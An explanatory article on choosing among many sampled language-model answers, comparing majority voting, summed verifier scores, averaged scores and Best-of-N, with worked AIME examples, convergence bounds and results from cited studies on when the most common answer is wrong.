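# When the Most Common Answer Is Wrong: Majority Voting and Averaged Verifier Scores

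## Sampling many answers and choosing one

A language model that gets a hard question wrong on one attempt may get it right on another. Repeated sampling uses this by having the model attempt the same question many times, after which a separate step picks one of the answers. Picking is easy when software can check every attempt, for example by running tests on a computer program. Most questions, including most mathematics problems posed in words, have no such check, so the system's developers have to choose an answer without knowing the right one. Two common methods are counting how often each answer occurs and having a model grade the attempts. Both can fail when the model's most common answer is wrong.

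*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) gives an example from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest of 15 difficult questions. The question asks for the number of triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) that satisfy a + b + c = 300 and a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000. The answer is 601. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, attempted the question 200 times and gave 15 different answers. The answer 1 came up 124 times, 7 came up 21 times, 0 came up 14 times, and 601 came up once. The 1s may have come from attempts that found the solution (100, 100, 100) and looked no further, although every triple that sums to 300 and contains at least one 100 works.

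Few people would pay for 200 attempts at one question, so suppose we draw 20 of them at random. We might get twelve with the final answer 1, three with 7, two with 0, and one each with 6, 4 and 601. The system has to return one of these six answers. We call the model that wrote the attempts the solver and each attempt a solution. N is the number of solutions per problem, here 20.

This particular twenty is a lucky one, because nine times in ten a random twenty would miss the only correct solution. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, therefore separate two things that repeated sampling needs. One is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is correct (programmers know it as pass@N). The other, which they call precision, is the ability to pick the correct solution out of the collection. To estimate coverage they draw a large pool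 of solutions for each problem and work out how likely a random subset is to include a correct one. With P solutions in the pool, c of them correct, that chance is

$$1 - \binom{P-c}{N} \Big/ \binom{P}{N},$$

and coverage is its average over the problems. For the AIME question P is 200, c is 1 and N is 20, which gives 10%. A method that only chooses among the sampled answers can never score above coverage.

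### Why repeated solutions differ

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, token t has probability

$$\frac{\exp(z_t/\gamma)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i/\gamma)},$$

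where γ is the temperature. The software draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and the model continues from there. Suppose that only two tokens have any real chance and that their scores differ by 1. At temperature 1 the higher-scoring token comes up 73% of the time, at 0.7 about 81%, and at 0.5 about 88%. Since each token depends on everything before it, one different draw early on can send a solution down another route altogether.

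At temperature 0 the model always takes the highest-scoring token, so every solution should be identical. In practice, commercial model services still return varying text at that setting, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines why. To get varied solutions, researchers instead raise the temperature. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, draw four solutions per problem at temperature 0.7, and the earliest work on voting used values between 0.5 and 0.7.

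### Grouping and counting

Twenty solutions to a competition problem can share a final answer even though they will rarely match word for word. A short program extracts the final answer from each solution and puts all solutions with the same answer *a* into an answer group, whose size is n(a). In the twenty above, n(1) is 12 and n(601) is 1.

AIME problems suit this well because, under the Mathematical Association of America's rules, every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Two of the 200 Gemini solutions gave the answers 45,451 and 45,151, which a one-line filter could have removed. On other problems, the program has to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. Otherwise it will count them separately, and the right answer may lose its lead. Agrawal and colleagues normalise answers according to their type and drop solutions whose answer the program cannot read.

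A majority vote returns the most common answer, even if fewer than half of the solutions reach it, so "plurality vote" would be more exact. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and gave it its other common name, self-consistency. They had a model write out its reasoning before answering, sampled many solutions, discarded the reasoning and counted the answers. A large part of the method's appeal is that it needs no additional model or training.

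Majority voting assumes, as Wang and colleagues hypothesized, that correct reasoning processes "tend to have greater agreement in their final answer than incorrect processes". Because there are many ways to make a mistake, wrong solutions should scatter over different answers. On the AIME question, however, 124 of the 199 wrong solutions give the same answer. Within months of Wang and colleagues' paper, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) warned in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* that the vote may fail when only a minority of the reasoning paths are sound. Ma and Zhang (2026) open *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* with the same caution. A count of final answers contains no information about the reasoning that led to them, so it cannot show whether the most common answer is correct.

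### Verifiers

A verifier is a model that judges whether a solution is correct without access to the reference answer. It may be a separate model or the solver itself with a different prompt. In the AIME case, Gemini 1.5 Pro graded its own solutions. A verdict is one judgement of one solution, either 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.

Trained verifiers for mathematical reasoning date from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), in which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built one for grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 solutions to every training problem, labelled each by whether it reached the right final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. For each new problem, the solver wrote 100 solutions, the verifier scored them, and the system returned the one with the highest score, a procedure called Best-of-N. The general idea of ranking a model's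 candidate outputs is older; Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trace it to a 2005 paper on parsing sentences. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that the training labels count a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Best-of-N chooses the single solution that the verifier scores highest, without grouping solutions by their final answer. A correct solution that occurs once in twenty can therefore win. But a wrong solution can also win if the verifier overrates it, and the twelve solutions that end in 1 give that answer twelve chances to be overrated.

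Cobbe's verifier was discriminative. A discriminative verifier reads the problem and the solution in one forward pass, meaning one run of the text through the network, and outputs a single score, often between 0 and 1, without writing any text. Engineers build one by adding a small component, called a scalar head, to a language model to produce the score. Scoring a solution takes little compute, and there is no point in running the verifier twice on the same input because it gives the same score.

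A generative verifier writes out its reasoning about the solution and ends with a verdict. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both, and the solution under review priced the pair at $8. The verifier worked through the solution step by step, calculated $20 before the discount and $16 after it, marked the step as incorrect and finished with "No". Their discriminative verifier had given the same solution a score of 0.999. The example was chosen to make a point, so it is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that written reasoning lets the verifier redo a calculation and compare the result with the solution's.

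A generative verifier samples its text just as a solver does, so a second run on the same solution may produce a different verdict. Running the verifier several times on each solution is therefore worthwhile, but it takes a lot of compute. By Montgomery and colleagues' count, N solutions with M verdicts each require N(1 + M) long pieces of generated text, so twenty solutions with four verdicts each require 100.

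### Three meanings of "voting"

Papers on this subject use "voting" for three different operations, sometimes on the same page, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

The majority vote counts the solver's answers. Twelve solutions say 1, three say 7, and 1 wins. No verifier takes part.

Voting over verdicts combines repeated checks of a single solution. Suppose the verifier checks the lone solution ending in 601 four times and returns 1, 1, 0 and 1. Three of the four verdicts are favourable, so the solution passes. Zhang and colleagues call their version of this majority voting, but they average the probability of the word "Yes" over all the runs. An average keeps more information than a pass or fail. Three favourable verdicts out of four and four out of four both pass, but their averages are 0.75 and 1. Both methods reduce the noise in the grade of one solution, and neither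 depends on how many other solutions share its answer.

Weighted voting adds up the verifier's scores within each answer group and returns the answer with the largest total. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as the "voting verifier", and Montgomery and colleagues call it weighted self-consistency. The summed score depends on both how highly the verifier scores each solution and how many solutions are in the group. With four verdicts on each solution, the answer 1 has 48 chances to be approved and the answer 601 has four. If the verifier wrongly approves just five of those 48, the answer 1 wins even if all four verdicts for 601 are approvals.

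### The claim about averages

Dividing each answer's total score by the number of verdicts behind it removes the advantage an answer gets from having more verdicts. Shi and Jin (2025) argue for this in *Heimdall*, which describes a generative verifier of the same name developed at ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company. The verifier is prompted to think step by step about whether a solution's final answer is correct and to end with a 1 or a 0.

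Shi and Jin treat choosing an answer as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each distinct answer is a machine, or "arm", and each verdict is one pull of that arm, with a reward of 1 or 0. When the solver writes another solution that ends in 601, the arm for 601 receives M more pulls. The natural score for an answer is its average reward, so extra pulls make a frequent answer's average more reliable but give it no bonus. Because an answer with few pulls can have a high average by luck, they also subtract a penalty that is larger for answers with fewer verdicts, and call the result Pessimistic Verification. This approach requires answers that can be grouped, which they point out is not straightforward for proofs.

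They justify the design by arguing that majority voting is "trapped in the bias of the solver", for instance when a wrong answer occurs more often than the correct one. But as N and M grow, they argue, the verification scores stabilise and deserve more trust, because verifying is often easier than solving.

The exact claim uses two more quantities, which describe the models rather than any particular batch of samples. The first, p(a), is the probability that a solution from a given solver, with a given prompt and temperature, ends in answer *a*. The second, v(a), is the average probability that the verifier accepts a solution ending in *a*. An average is needed because the verifier may accept different solutions with the same answer with different probabilities. For example, one solution may derive 601 cleanly, while another may reach it through a gap in the argument.

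| Symbol | Meaning | In the AIME example |
|---|---|---|
| N | solutions sampled for a problem | 20 |
| M | verdicts taken on each solution | 4 |
| n(a) | sampled solutions that end in answer *a* | n(1) = 12, n(601) = 1 |
| p(a) | probability that one solution ends in *a* | roughly 0.62 for 1 and 0.005 for 601, judging by the pool of 200 |
| v(a) | average probability that the verifier accepts a solution ending in *a* | unknown until a verifier has graded the solutions |

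Shi and Jin define N and M in the same way, though parts of their experimental section swap the two letters.

As N grows, the majority vote settles on the answer with the highest p(a), which on the AIME question is 1. The average verdict on an answer settles on v(a), which does not depend on p(a). To that extent the claim is sound, but v(a) can itself favour a wrong answer. If a verifier scores the tidy argument for 1 higher than a correct derivation of 601, more solutions and more verdicts will only make the wrong choice more certain. Averaging selects the correct answer when its v(a) is higher than that of every wrong answer in the sample. The remark that verifying is often easier than solving is a reason to hope for this, but it allows for exceptions.

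## Recognising problems where the majority is wrong

The modal answer is the one that the solver is most likely to give, and the majority vote settles on it as N grows. A wrong-majority problem is one where some wrong answer is more frequent than the correct one, even if fewer than half of the solutions give it. With enough solutions, the vote fails on such a problem almost every time.

### Why the vote settles on the modal answer

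Let a₁ be the modal answer and b any other answer. Suppose each solution scores +1 if it ends in a₁, −1 if it ends in b and 0 otherwise. The scores add up to n(a₁) − n(b), so b ties or beats a₁ only if the total is zero or less. The expected score is p(a₁) − p(b), which is positive because a₁ is more likely than b. The solutions are independent draws from the same distribution, so the average score approaches this value as N grows, and the probability that b ties or beats a₁ approaches zero.

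Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, gives the speed. For N marks between −1 and 1, the average falls short of its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−Nt²/2). Let Δ be the gap in probability between the modal answer and the runner-up, and K the number of possible answers. Each of the K − 1 rivals then has a chance of at most exp(−NΔ²/2), and adding these up gives

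$$P(\text{vote returns } a_1) \;\ge\; 1-(K-1)\,e^{-N\Delta^2/2}.$$

Under this bound, halving the gap Δ quadruples the number of samples needed. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that no analysis can improve on this rate in general, by constructing two-answer cases in which a vote over 1/Δ² samples or fewer fails with a probability that does not shrink as Δ shrinks.

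The bound is loose when the rival is rare. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, use a sharper one based on square roots. If a wrong answer w is modal and c is the correct answer, then

$$P(\text{vote returns } c) \;\le\; \Bigl(1-\bigl(\sqrt{p(w)}-\sqrt{p(c)}\bigr)^2\Bigr)^N.$$

For the AIME question with 20 solutions, Hoeffding's inequality gives at most a 2.3% chance that the answer 601 gets at least as many votes as the answer 1. The sharper bound lowers this to less than one in a million. The same square-root gap appears in an earlier paper on classifiers, *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification* (2023). The paper also shows that, as the number of votes grows, the error rate goes to 0 if the correct class is the most likely one and to 1 if any wrong class is more likely.

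### Coverage rises while the vote gets worse

If each solution is independently correct with probability p, at least one of N is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. This probability, called coverage, rises towards 1 as N grows, for any p above zero. On a problem where the most common answer is wrong, the accuracy of majority voting falls towards 0 as N grows, even though the sample is more likely to contain a correct solution.

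Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.3, one wrong answer has probability 0.4, and the remaining 0.3 is spread over so many other answers that none of them comes up twice. The figures below assume that ties are broken at random.

| Solutions (N) | Coverage | Vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 36% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 30% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 20% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 11% |
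| 200 | over 99.9% | 4% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

Voting improves accuracy slightly at first. With a handful of solutions, the one-off answers are outvoted, and the correct answer still beats the common wrong one fairly often. As more solutions are added, the wrong answer wins more often because it is the more common of the two. An engineer who compared one solution with five would conclude that voting helps on this problem, but the gain is gone by N = 20.

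If the correct answer still has probability 0.3 but seven wrong answers have probability 0.1 each, the solver is wrong just as often and coverage is still 97% at N = 10, but the vote converges on the correct answer. By the square-root bound, the vote is right at least 97% of the time with 100 solutions.

Majority voting tends to fail when some wrong answer is more common than the correct one. With only two possible answers, this happens when p, the probability that a sampled answer is correct, is below one half. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, covers this case: the majority of a large jury of independent members is almost certainly right if each juror is right with probability above one half, and almost certainly wrong if that probability is below one half. With more than two possible answers, a p above one half still guarantees that the vote ends up correct, but a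 much smaller p can be enough.

### The modal ceiling

As the number of sampled solutions grows, the vote's average accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems whose modal answer is correct. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call this share the modal ceiling and measure it on existing logs of sampled solutions. One log holds 256 solutions by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. A single solution was correct about 27% of the time. The vote's accuracy reached 45% by about 64 solutions and then barely changed, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, rose to 88%.

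More than half of the model's solutions were correct on only 20% of the problems. Therefore, more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where most solutions were wrong but their answers differed, so the correct answer still got the most votes. A rule that rejected every answer with less than half the votes would have lost those successes.

Bay and Yearick also analysed Brown and colleagues' logs for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, which contain 10,000 solutions per problem. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage was 100%, but majority voting was correct on only 87% of problems. For the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the gap was three points. All these models date from 2024 and are weak by current standards, so the sizes of these gaps are not a reliable guide to newer solvers.

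Majority voting with newer models still falls short of coverage on harder problems. Ma and Zhang took 150 questions from mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026 and sampled 16 solutions to each from three open reasoning models. Averaged over the models, the vote was correct on 78.4% of questions and coverage was 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, at least one of the 16 solutions had the correct answer 43% of the time.

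| Source | Problems | Solver | N | Coverage | Vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay and Yearick | MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 88% | 45% | 43 points |
| Bay and Yearick | GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 100% | 87% | 13 points |
| Bay and Yearick | GSM8K | Llama-3-70B | 10,000 | 100% | 97% | 3 points |
| Ma and Zhang | 150 contest questions | three open reasoning models | 16 | 87.7% | 78.4% | 9.3 points |

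Average accuracy can rise above its limit before settling there, so the limit is not strictly a "ceiling". Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, analyses problems with two possible answers. In one example, the solver is right with probability 0.8 on 60% of the problems and with probability 0.3 on the other 40%. One vote gives an accuracy of 60%, three give 62.4% and five give 63.0%. The average then falls back towards 60%, because accuracy keeps falling on the hard problems after it has nearly stopped rising on the easy ones. Other mixtures produce a dip followed by a recovery, and Liu constructs one in which the curve changes direction infinitely often. Whether a benchmark average rises or falls at small N is therefore a poor guide to what happens at larger N.

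The gap between the probabilities of the top two answers is a better guide to when the vote will stabilise than the number of "effective answers", which Bay and Yearick define as 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. They suggest that the vote stabilises after roughly that many solutions. The worked example with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3 has about four effective answers, but the vote still returns the correct answer 30% of the time at N = 20 and takes hundreds of solutions to settle.

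### Concentrated and scattered errors

Whether a solver with a given error rate produces wrong majorities depends on how its errors are distributed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with a collision index, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong solutions to a problem give the same answer. With W wrong solutions in total, it is

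$$C=\sum_{a\ \text{wrong}} \frac{n(a)\,(n(a)-1)}{W(W-1)}.$$

An index near 0 means the errors are scattered, and an index of 1 means they are all the same. For Gemini's 200 attempts at the AIME question, the index is about 0.4, almost entirely because of the 124 solutions that end in 1.

Althoubi used the index to test whether written reasoning makes errors more alike. The test used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long reasoning text using the same weights, so differences in training could not affect the comparison. Althoubi ran the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions both ways on five benchmarks, with eight solutions per problem. Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. With the smaller model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Althoubi also compared the two modes only on problems where both made at least two errors. Nine comparisons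 had enough such problems, and reasoning raised the index in all nine, so the increase does not arise only because the problems left unsolved with reasoning are harder.

Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the solutions were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancel in the overall benefit from voting. On MATH-500, voting recovered about a quarter of the missing accuracy, with or without reasoning. A better solver will thus usually have fewer problems where the majority is wrong, but its solutions may agree more firmly on the wrong answer to those that remain.

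### Voting on hard science questions

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, is a hard test for majority voting. Each question has four options, so wrong answers can split among only three, and the question writers designed those three to be plausible. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) sampled 64 solutions per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the expected accuracy of a 64-solution vote with that of a single solution. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

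Average accuracy nevertheless rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This was possible because most of the losses were small. A question that the solver gets right 10% of the time can lose at most 10 points, whereas one that it gets right 45% of the time, with the rest split among three wrong options, can gain 55. Bahuguna counts even a slight decrease as a failure of voting, so the failure percentages are a reason to look at individual questions but do not show that the models would have done better without voting. Llama's result is also weaker evidence than Qwen's, because its starting accuracy of 27.3% is close to the 25% that random guessing would score.

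Bahuguna then looked for a signal that took little compute and could identify the questions on which voting does harm. One candidate was the model's average uncertainty over all the tokens in a solution. It failed because only one of the roughly 600 tokens in a typical solution was the answer letter, so the average mostly reflected how predictable the prose was.

Measuring confidence at the answer letter avoids that dilution. Bahuguna compared the probability of the letter that Qwen chose with that of the next most likely letter. Even in solutions that disagreed with the majority, the odds in favour of the chosen letter were typically hundreds of millions to one. This is probably because the reasoning has already reached an answer by the time the model writes the letter, so the letter's probability reflects that conclusion and carries little information about whether it is right. Across different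 questions, 82% of correct solutions had very high confidence, against 76% of incorrect ones. But a selector has to choose among solutions to the same question, and there Bahuguna found no detectable difference between correct and incorrect solutions.

Althoubi tested confidence more directly by using it to weight the votes. In 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, no weighting scheme significantly beat a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. These results cover only signals that a solver produces while it writes, so a verifier that reads the finished solution might do better.

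### Polling several models

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether polling several models, which could make different mistakes, solves the problem. They took 25 answers from each of five open models with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, giving 125 votes per question. The yes-or-no questions covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. None of their five ways of combining the votes, including two that used the models' stated confidence, consistently beat a single answer.

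On yes-or-no questions, any two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. The team's results on mathematics are more informative because wrong answers there can differ. On 53% of the MATH benchmark questions that more than one model got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer. Within a single model, the most common wrong answer accounted for 65–87% of all wrong solutions on MATH and 20–63% on AIME.

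To see whether shared knowledge was the only cause of the correlation between models, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave the models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, so some of the correlation evidently comes from shared habits in choosing. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 did little to help, changing a model's most common answer on only 2.9% of the questions. The conference summary, under the final title *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, suggests that agreement may still serve as a warning that a question needs further checks. A second model is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and a developer has to measure this for each pair.

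### Diagnosing the failure on labelled problems

To check whether a system suffers from wrong majorities, an evaluator needs a set of problems with known answers that resemble the ones the system will face. For each problem, the evaluator draws a pool of solutions several times larger than the N that the system will use. The formula in the previous section then gives coverage at N. To measure the vote's accuracy at N, the evaluator draws many random subsets of N solutions from the pool, takes the majority answer in each and records how often it is correct.

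The most that any selector can gain over the vote is coverage minus vote accuracy, both measured at the same N. How much of that gain a verifier achieves depends on how much more often it accepts correct solutions than wrong ones. The vote's error rate can be much higher than the possible gain. Li and Long sampled nine solutions per problem on MATH-500. With gpt-4.1-mini as the solver, the vote returned a wrong answer 28.4% of the time, and with Qwen2.5-7B it did so 27.2% of the time. For each model, the correct answer appeared in the sample but lost the vote on only 6.6% of problems. On nearly all the other problems where the vote was wrong, the correct answer never appeared, so no selector could have chosen it. Li and Long cut solutions off at 1,024 tokens, which may have kept the models from reaching some correct answers.

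Multiple-choice questions distort the measure in the other direction. A solver that guesses at random among four options has 99% coverage with 16 solutions, so most of the apparent room for improvement comes from lucky guesses. These are much rarer with free-form answers.

The second quantity to calculate is each problem's vote margin, which Li and Long define as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most common wrong answer. A negative margin identifies a wrong-majority problem. Each answer's share of the pool gives an estimate of its probability, but estimating small margins accurately takes a large pool. If the correct answer has probability 0.3 and the most common wrong answer has probability 0.4, a pool of 64 solutions gives a standard error of about 0.10, as large as the margin. Halving the error takes about 280 solutions. Problems with estimated margins close to zero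 are best treated as undecided.

A final check is to plot the vote's accuracy against N for each problem. A curve that keeps falling at larger N confirms a wrong majority, but a rise between one solution and five does not rule one out, as the worked example showed. Plotting the problems with positive and negative margins separately also helps, because the overall average can stay flat while one group improves and the other gets worse. The subsets should be much smaller than the pool, since subsets that contain nearly all of it will nearly all return the same answer.

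A developer who also uses these problems to choose N, the prompt or the selection rule should measure final accuracy on other problems. Li and Long picked the best of 25 configurations of gpt-4.1-mini on a sample of problems and calculated a standard 95% upper limit for its error rate. The error rate on the remaining problems exceeded that limit in 22.5% of trials, instead of the intended 5%.

### Why agreement is not enough without labels

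On a new problem, the system has the answer counts but not the correct answer. Suppose 40 of 100 solutions give one answer, 30 give another and the rest are scattered. The counts could be the same whether the first or the second answer were correct. Any rule that uses only the counts must make the same choice in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. Sampling more solutions gives a better estimate of how often the solver produces each answer, but it does not resolve this ambiguity. Statistical methods such as *CITE* (2026) can certify, with a chosen error rate, that an answer is the one the solver gives most often, but not that it is correct.

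Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 sampled answers from three OpenAI models to GPQA and AIME questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy in every setting, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. When at least 80% of a model's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time for gpt-4.1 and 28% of the time for the smaller gpt-4.1-mini when prompted to reason step by step. The same level of agreement can therefore go with quite different accuracy in two solvers, and measuring that accuracy for a given solver requires labelled problems. The data came from 53 participants in a university course who wrote their own prompts, but in Ding's smaller rerun with a fixed prompt, gpt-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than gpt-4.1-mini's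 did without being more accurate.

Stronger models make fewer such errors but still make them. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, asking each question in several forms, such as with different wording or in another language. According to Bahuguna's account, the models answered about nine in ten questions correctly, but 60% of their errors were highly consistent across the variants. The two models also shared these consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent.

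## Combining the verifier's judgements: sums, averages and penalties

The counts of answers can look the same whether the majority is right or wrong, so a selector also needs the verifier's verdicts. How it combines the two can determine which answer it selects. Suppose a solver writes 20 solutions to a problem. Twelve give the same wrong answer, four give the correct answer, and the other four each give a different wrong answer. The verifier accepts each correct solution with probability 0.8 and each wrong one with probability 0.3. Over many verdicts, the scores are as follows.

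| Answer | Solutions | Summed score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent wrong answer | 12 | 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Correct answer | 4 | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Each of the four other wrong answers | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Majority voting returns the frequent wrong answer. Summing the verifier's scores also returns it, by 3.6 to 3.2, even though the verifier accepts correct solutions far more often than wrong ones. Averaging the scores returns the correct answer, by 0.8 to 0.3.

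### The conditions for a sum and for an average

As N grows, the summed score divided by N approaches p(a)v(a), the answer's frequency times its average acceptance rate. With enough solutions, the sum returns the correct answer c if

$$p(c)\,v(c) > p(w)\,v(w) \quad\text{for every wrong answer } w,$$

while the mean needs only

$$v(c) > v(w) \quad\text{for every wrong answer } w.$$

*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves the first condition for normally distributed scores. The probability that the sum picks the correct answer goes to 1 if the inequality holds for every wrong answer, and to 0 if it is reversed for any wrong answer.

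When the verifier gives each solution a single 0-or-1 verdict, adding up the verdicts counts the approved solutions, so the summed score is a majority vote among those solutions. A solution ends in *a* and is approved with probability p(a)v(a), so everything known about the majority vote still applies with p(a)v(a) in place of p(a), including slow convergence when two answers have similar values. In the example, the products are 0.18 and 0.16, and it takes about 2,300 solutions before the wrong answer wins 95% of the time. With 20 solutions, the two answers are almost equally likely to win.

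Dividing the first condition by p(c)v(w) gives v(c)/v(w) > p(w)/p(c). The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as often the verifier accepts correct solutions as wrong ones. Here it is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, but the wrong answer is three times as frequent as the correct one, so the sum fails. If the verifier accepted only 25% of wrong solutions, the ratio would be 3.2 and the sum would succeed.

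The sum's dependence on frequency can also help. Suppose the twelve solutions are correct, but the verifier wrongly favours a rival answer: it accepts the twelve 50% of the time and the four solutions with the rival answer 60% of the time. The sum still selects the correct answer, by 6.0 to 2.4, while the mean selects the wrong one. Replacing the sum with a mean removes this protection on every problem where the majority is right.

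*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) presents weighted voting as a safe improvement on the plain vote. It shows that the accuracy of both approaches a limit as N grows, and that the limit is higher for weighted voting as long as correct solutions receive higher scores on average. On a given problem, if v(c) is above v(w) for every wrong answer, the weighted sum picks the correct answer whenever the plain vote does. But a verifier can score correct solutions higher on average over a whole benchmark and still score them lower on particular problems, where the sum can replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one. Even when v(c) is higher, the sum corrects a wrong majority only if the majority's lead is smaller than the likelihood ratio.

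Li and colleagues compared the summed score with voting alone and the verifier alone, using 100 solutions per question. On grade-school word problems with OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the vote scored 80.0%, the verifier 65.9% and the summed score 82.3%. With the much weaker davinci model, the vote scored 21.3%, the verifier 27.0% and the summed score 30.6%. On CLUTRR, however, which tests working out family relationships from short stories, davinci's vote scored 45.9% and the verifier 93.2%, so the vote counts could add little, and the summed score was slightly lower than the verifier's at 92.5%.

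### Counting approved solutions

A system that takes several verdicts on each solution may first reduce them to a single pass or fail by majority, and then count the solutions that passed. In the example, over many verdicts, a solution with an acceptance rate of 0.3 fails and one with a rate of 0.8 passes, so the correct answer wins 4 to 0.

Approving solutions by a majority of verdicts works here because the verifier accepts correct solutions more than half the time and wrong ones less than half the time. Suppose instead that it accepts wrong solutions 55% of the time. With enough verdicts, the majority then approves wrong and correct solutions alike, and the wrong answer wins by 12 to 4, as it does in the plain vote. Extra verdicts increase the error, since a single verdict accepts 55% of wrong solutions and a majority of 101 verdicts accepts about 84%. Adding up the average scores without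 the pass mark also favours the wrong answer, by 6.6 to 3.2. Taking the mean score for each answer instead gives 0.8 for the correct answer and 0.55 for the wrong one, so the correct answer is returned.

A pass mark of 0.7 would also separate the two kinds of solution, but the developer would need labelled problems to find it. Acceptance rates vary between problems, so a mark that suits one may be useless on another. Comparing answers to the same problem by their mean scores requires no pass mark.

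Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that weighted voting can keep failing, however many solutions it uses, even if every score is exactly right. Their result covers graded scores, where a wrong answer may deserve partial credit. If an answer worth half marks is more than twice as frequent as the fully correct one, it has the larger total. If the weights rise more steeply with the score, the half-marks answer must be even more frequent to win, but *Best-of-Majority* shows that any fixed weighting fails on some problem.

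### Why a plain average is fragile

The four answers that occur once each have played no part so far, because their long-run averages are only 0.3. With few verdicts, they matter a great deal. If the verifier judges each solution once, an answer with one solution has a mean score of either 0 or 1. The probability that at least one of the four gets a perfect 1 is

$$1-0.7^4 \approx 0.76.$$

The correct answer gets an average score of 1 only if the verifier approves all four of its solutions, which happens 41% of the time. A single lucky approval therefore often beats three approvals out of four. Larger samples make the problem worse because they usually contain more rare answers, each with a chance of a perfect score.

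Repeated verdicts reduce this kind of luck. With 16 verdicts on each solution, the chance that any of the four single answers gets 12 or more approvals is about one in a thousand. But repetition doesn't help when the verifier approves a wrong solution almost every time. A large group still gives some protection, because its average covers several write-ups of the argument and is badly off only if the verifier misjudges most of them.

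### Best-of-N and the highest score

Best-of-N is more vulnerable to the same kind of luck. It picks a single solution, so any of the 16 wrong solutions in the pool can win, including the 12 with the same answer. With one verdict each, at least one of the 16 gets a perfect score 99.7% of the time. Several solutions then tie at 1, and if best-of-N breaks ties at random, it returns the correct answer 42% of the time.

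Cobbe and colleagues observed this weakness in their 2021 experiments with grade-school problems. The accuracy of their smaller, 6-billion-parameter verifier rose as they gave it up to 400 solutions per problem to rank, then began to fall as they added more. They suggested that searching through more solutions eventually produces "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". To counter this, they chose the final answer by taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions. This worked best with the top three to five solutions out of 100, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200.

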